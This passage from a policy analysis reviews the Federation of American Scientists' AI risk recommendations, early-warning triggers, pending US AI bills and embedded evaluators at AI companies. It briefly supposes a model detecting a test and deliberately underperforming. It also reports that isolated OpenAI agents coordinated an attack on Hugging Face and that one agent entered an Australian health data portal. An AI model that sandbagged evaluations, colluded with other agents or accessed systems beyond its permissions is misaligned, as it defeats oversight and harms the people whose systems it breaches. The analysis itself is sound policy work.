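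- **Verification** checks that engineers built what the specification required. If the specification called for comparing every order with an up-to-date database, they confirm that the program does so.
- **Validation** checks that the program suits its real purpose, which is to keep dangerous DNA away from people who would misuse it.

The program could pass verification and still fail validation. If an attacker used AI to design a harmful sequence unlike anything in the database, the program would meet its specification but let the order through.

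FAS thinks all four are underdeveloped for AI. It wants testers to follow particular routes to harm, such as the stages of a cyberattack, and find out whether AI removes the steps that hold attackers back. It also wants them to measure people and AI working together. The hardest task is developing a method for turning a test score into an estimate of risk, which the biology trials couldn't provide.

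### A warning tied to a decision

For early warning, FAS recommends tracking the supply of chips and data centers, the use of AI across industries, and the share of AI research that AI does itself. It also wants thresholds for specific abilities, such as working alone for long periods, in place of disputed terms like AGI. FAS cautions that all this could become "dashboard theater" if nobody acts on the numbers. In the booklet, it asks the government to tie a small set of indicators to decision points, but neither document gives a worked example.

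A useful indicator would need a measure, a trigger level, someone to confirm the result, and an action that officials have agreed on in advance. Take the length of hacking task that a model can complete reliably, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hospitals will be in serious danger once models can handle 16-hour tasks, that the length doubles every four months, and that hospitals need eight months to take their oldest systems off the internet. Eight months allows two doublings, so the trigger has to be 4 hours:

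Trigger = danger level ÷ 2^(preparation time ÷ doubling time) = 16 ÷ 2^(8 ÷ 4) = 4 hours

When CAISI confirmed that a model had passed the 4-hour trigger, the health department would release money that Congress had already approved, and hospitals would start work. The trigger would have to be 2 hours if officials spent four months confirming the result and arguing about it, or 1 hour if they acted at once but the length of tasks doubled every two months. A trigger near the danger level would therefore come too late when preparation is slow.

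The measurement could also fail. Testers may have too few long tasks to judge models near the danger level, a problem Britain's AI Security Institute has already had. If a model detected the test and deliberately underperformed, the warning would come late.

Early triggers will sometimes be false alarms, so they should start actions that are worthwhile anyway, such as replacing old hospital equipment. Drastic actions, such as blocking a product for a year, would be much harder to justify on the same evidence, so they need a higher trigger and stronger confirmation.

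### Does the package suit all three views of AI?

FAS writes in the booklet that it designed the recommendations to hold across different views of AI's future. *Converging Risks* is more modest, saying that the value of each pillar depends on the view and that the package is mainly for a future somewhere between the normal-technology and autonomous-power views.

Someone who holds the mirage view would welcome the advice to buy AI carefully and the testing, which would expose products that don't work. But they would see chip restrictions and exercises about rogue AI as a waste of money.

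The normal-technology view fits these recommendations best, because the deployment rules and the investments in resilience are both based on the assumption that institutions determine how much harm AI does. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks.

On the autonomous-power view, measuring how much AI research is done by AI can warn of recursive self-improvement. The right response to such a warning is less clear. FAS would move effort from one pillar to another and plan for containment, whereas Lifland would pause development. Someone who expects superintelligence soon could support nearly every measure in the package and still think the main danger would remain.

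Some measures make sense on all three views: technical staff in government, testing before purchase, incident reporting, better basic cybersecurity and DNA screening. FAS calls basic cyber defenses "no-regrets investments", and the phrase applies to most of that list. The views conflict on chips, model weights and closed access, so officials have to decide which view to believe. FAS offers policymakers five questions that can make that choice explicit but don't settle it.

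### Priorities, costs and thresholds

The foundation and pillars contain 32 groups of measures. FAS does not give their costs or say which to start first. It says the pillars are not a sequence, which is reasonable, but a government that could afford only some of the measures would still have to decide which to fund.

The conclusion of *Converging Risks* names six areas where risk reduction is most tractable, but these are the foundation and the five pillars again. It calls capacity "foundational", measurement "an immediate task", technical governance "a key first line of defense", and resilience "essential". Because the list covers every area, it doesn't help governments choose among them. FAS comes closest to stating a preference when it remarks that stronger institutions often reduce risk more than anything else does, even though they attract less attention than new AI capabilities.

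FAS also calls for thresholds but doesn't set any. It lists 23 open questions about implementation, including which indicators should trigger action, which capabilities justify tighter controls, what counts as meaningful human control in each field, and who qualifies as a trusted defender. The answers would make up most of the policy, so two governments could both adopt the package and end up with policies that have little in common.

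FAS could have said who should set the thresholds and by what date. It could also have given rough costs, which would have gone out of date more slowly than the thresholds. Leaving out the thresholds themselves is easier to defend, because cyber capabilities advanced so quickly that any number written in May 2026 might have been out of date by the autumn.

### Objections from both sides

People who want less regulation worry that safety rules will slow American companies and that different rules in every state will slow them further. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has tried to address both concerns. In June, he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

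FAS has a partial answer, since its proposed rules get stricter with risk, so most uses of AI would avoid the heavy requirements, and its access restrictions come with reviews. It treats the state laws in California and New York as evidence of what works, which is a reason to let states experiment, but it doesn't say whether a federal law should eventually override them. It also acknowledges that a list of trusted defenders could lead to favoritism or let industry capture the process. It doesn't estimate the cost of compliance, so it can't show that the benefits justify it.

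The opposite objection is that the package asks for too little. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), published a letter urging the Senate to give the government, not AI companies, the power to set binding safety standards. The letter also called for mandatory, independent audits, because companies decide what to disclose when transparency is voluntary. FLI, the project's funder, signed the letter. A week later, Senator Bernie Sanders went further and unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

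FAS recommends some binding requirements, particularly for high-risk deployments and model weights. For monitoring after release, it suggests voluntary standards for companies alongside government monitoring. None of the project's recommendations would give officials the power to block a dangerous model. This is the most serious gap, because an early warning is of little use to officials who have no authority to act on it.

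In response to calls for a general slowdown, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) argues that policy can't simply aim to hold back all AI capability, because the same capabilities help defenders. That is a good argument against slowing everything, but it doesn't apply to a ban on superintelligence that would still allow today's tools. In October, *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) repeated FAS's case for combining many policies, arguing that no single proposal can deal with every risk. Supporters of binding limits could agree and still want a limit to be one of the policies.

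### What Congress has proposed

The same article describes two incidents that had happened since May. Hundreds of OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and another OpenAI agent had got into a data portal of Australia's public health system. *Converging Risks* has little about how companies should restrain the agents they run themselves, apart from safety plans, containment research and measuring how much of their research is done by AI.

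Congress was slow at first. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The proposals became much stronger over the autumn.

The FRONTIER Act's history shows how far opinion moved. Obernolte introduced the bill in July, with Trahan among the cosponsors. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) describes it as setting uniform national standards to prevent a patchwork of state rules. In November, Trahan published a revision that sets a federal minimum and adds recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

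Two rival proposals followed in the first days of December. *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article by Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in the newsletter Transformer, compares the three as follows.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Distinctive feature | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organizations | No binding federal safety standards | Revised text from Trahan, November |
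| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Companies need approval before releasing an advanced model | Senator Adam Schiff announced it on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Binding standards, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft, 2 December |

All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in force. None has become law. Any that haven't passed when a new Congress meets in January will lapse, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them.

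The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, and two Democratic ones. Like the FAS package, it includes safety plans, incident reports and a larger role for CAISI. There is no evidence that the project influenced it. The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), cites recent incidents and expert warnings but doesn't mention FAS. The shared proposals were also common in Washington before May.

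The act goes beyond FAS's recommendations mainly in the powers it would give officials. CAISI could limit how quickly a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues interpret as the power to ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about 14-fold in 18 months.

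These powers would change CAISI's relationship with the companies. FAS describes trusted channels through which developers share models and report problems. A company may be less candid with an agency that can halt its product, though such an agency could also require information instead of requesting it. Congress could reduce this conflict by having companies send near-miss reports to a separate body, as is done in aviation.

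Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, which has not become law, would limit how the military uses AI. According to the Federation of American Scientists' press release for the project's gala, the act would turn two Pentagon guidelines into law, so that AI could neither decide on its own to kill a target nor conduct mass surveillance of Americans. It would also ban the use of AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. A law is harder for a defense secretary to set aside than a guideline, but unless the act defines what counts as a human decision, a person's ten-second approval might satisfy it.

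State governments have done more. California and New York had passed frontier AI laws before FAS published its report, and Illinois now has one too, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). All three laws focus on transparency, safety plans and incident reports. California has since proposed emergency shutdown powers and independent monitors inside AI laboratories.

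People who support regulation in general can still disagree widely about specific rules. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model.

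### Where the expertise should sit

FAS leaves open whether the new expertise should sit in Commerce, Defense, Energy, the intelligence agencies or some mixture, and the federal government hasn't decided either. The bills tend to place it in Commerce. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who received an award from FAS in May, has proposed an AI risk program in the Department of Energy. The White House put its Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

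At its first meeting, the force commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, and put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of setting up incident reporting (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). FAS asked for both, but the force is relying on defense and intelligence officials, who are used to handling secrets and acting quickly but less used to publishing what they learn. Hospitals and power companies would need to see the incident reports to benefit from them.

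### Assessors inside the companies

FAS asked for "evaluation partnerships" in May but did not specifically propose that outsiders work inside AI companies. Companies have since begun to allow this. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six people from the evaluator METR had access similar to that of Anthropic employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as groups that would work within agreed limits. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

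An assessor who attends meetings and reads internal results can notice that AI is speeding up AI research months before an official who sees only finished products can.

The companies chose the assessors and can end the agreements, which weakens these arrangements. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. But an auditor who depends on the client for the next contract has a reason to be lenient. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate mortgage securities that later collapsed.

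Government evaluators, as in the SAFE AI Act, would avoid that conflict but would need expertise the government lacks. The roundtable on cyber risks already doubted that CAISI had enough staff for its existing work, and AI companies can pay far higher salaries. As a compromise, companies could pay into a common fund that CAISI would use to hire and assign assessors. The assessors would answer to CAISI, which could pass their findings to whoever had the authority to stop a release.
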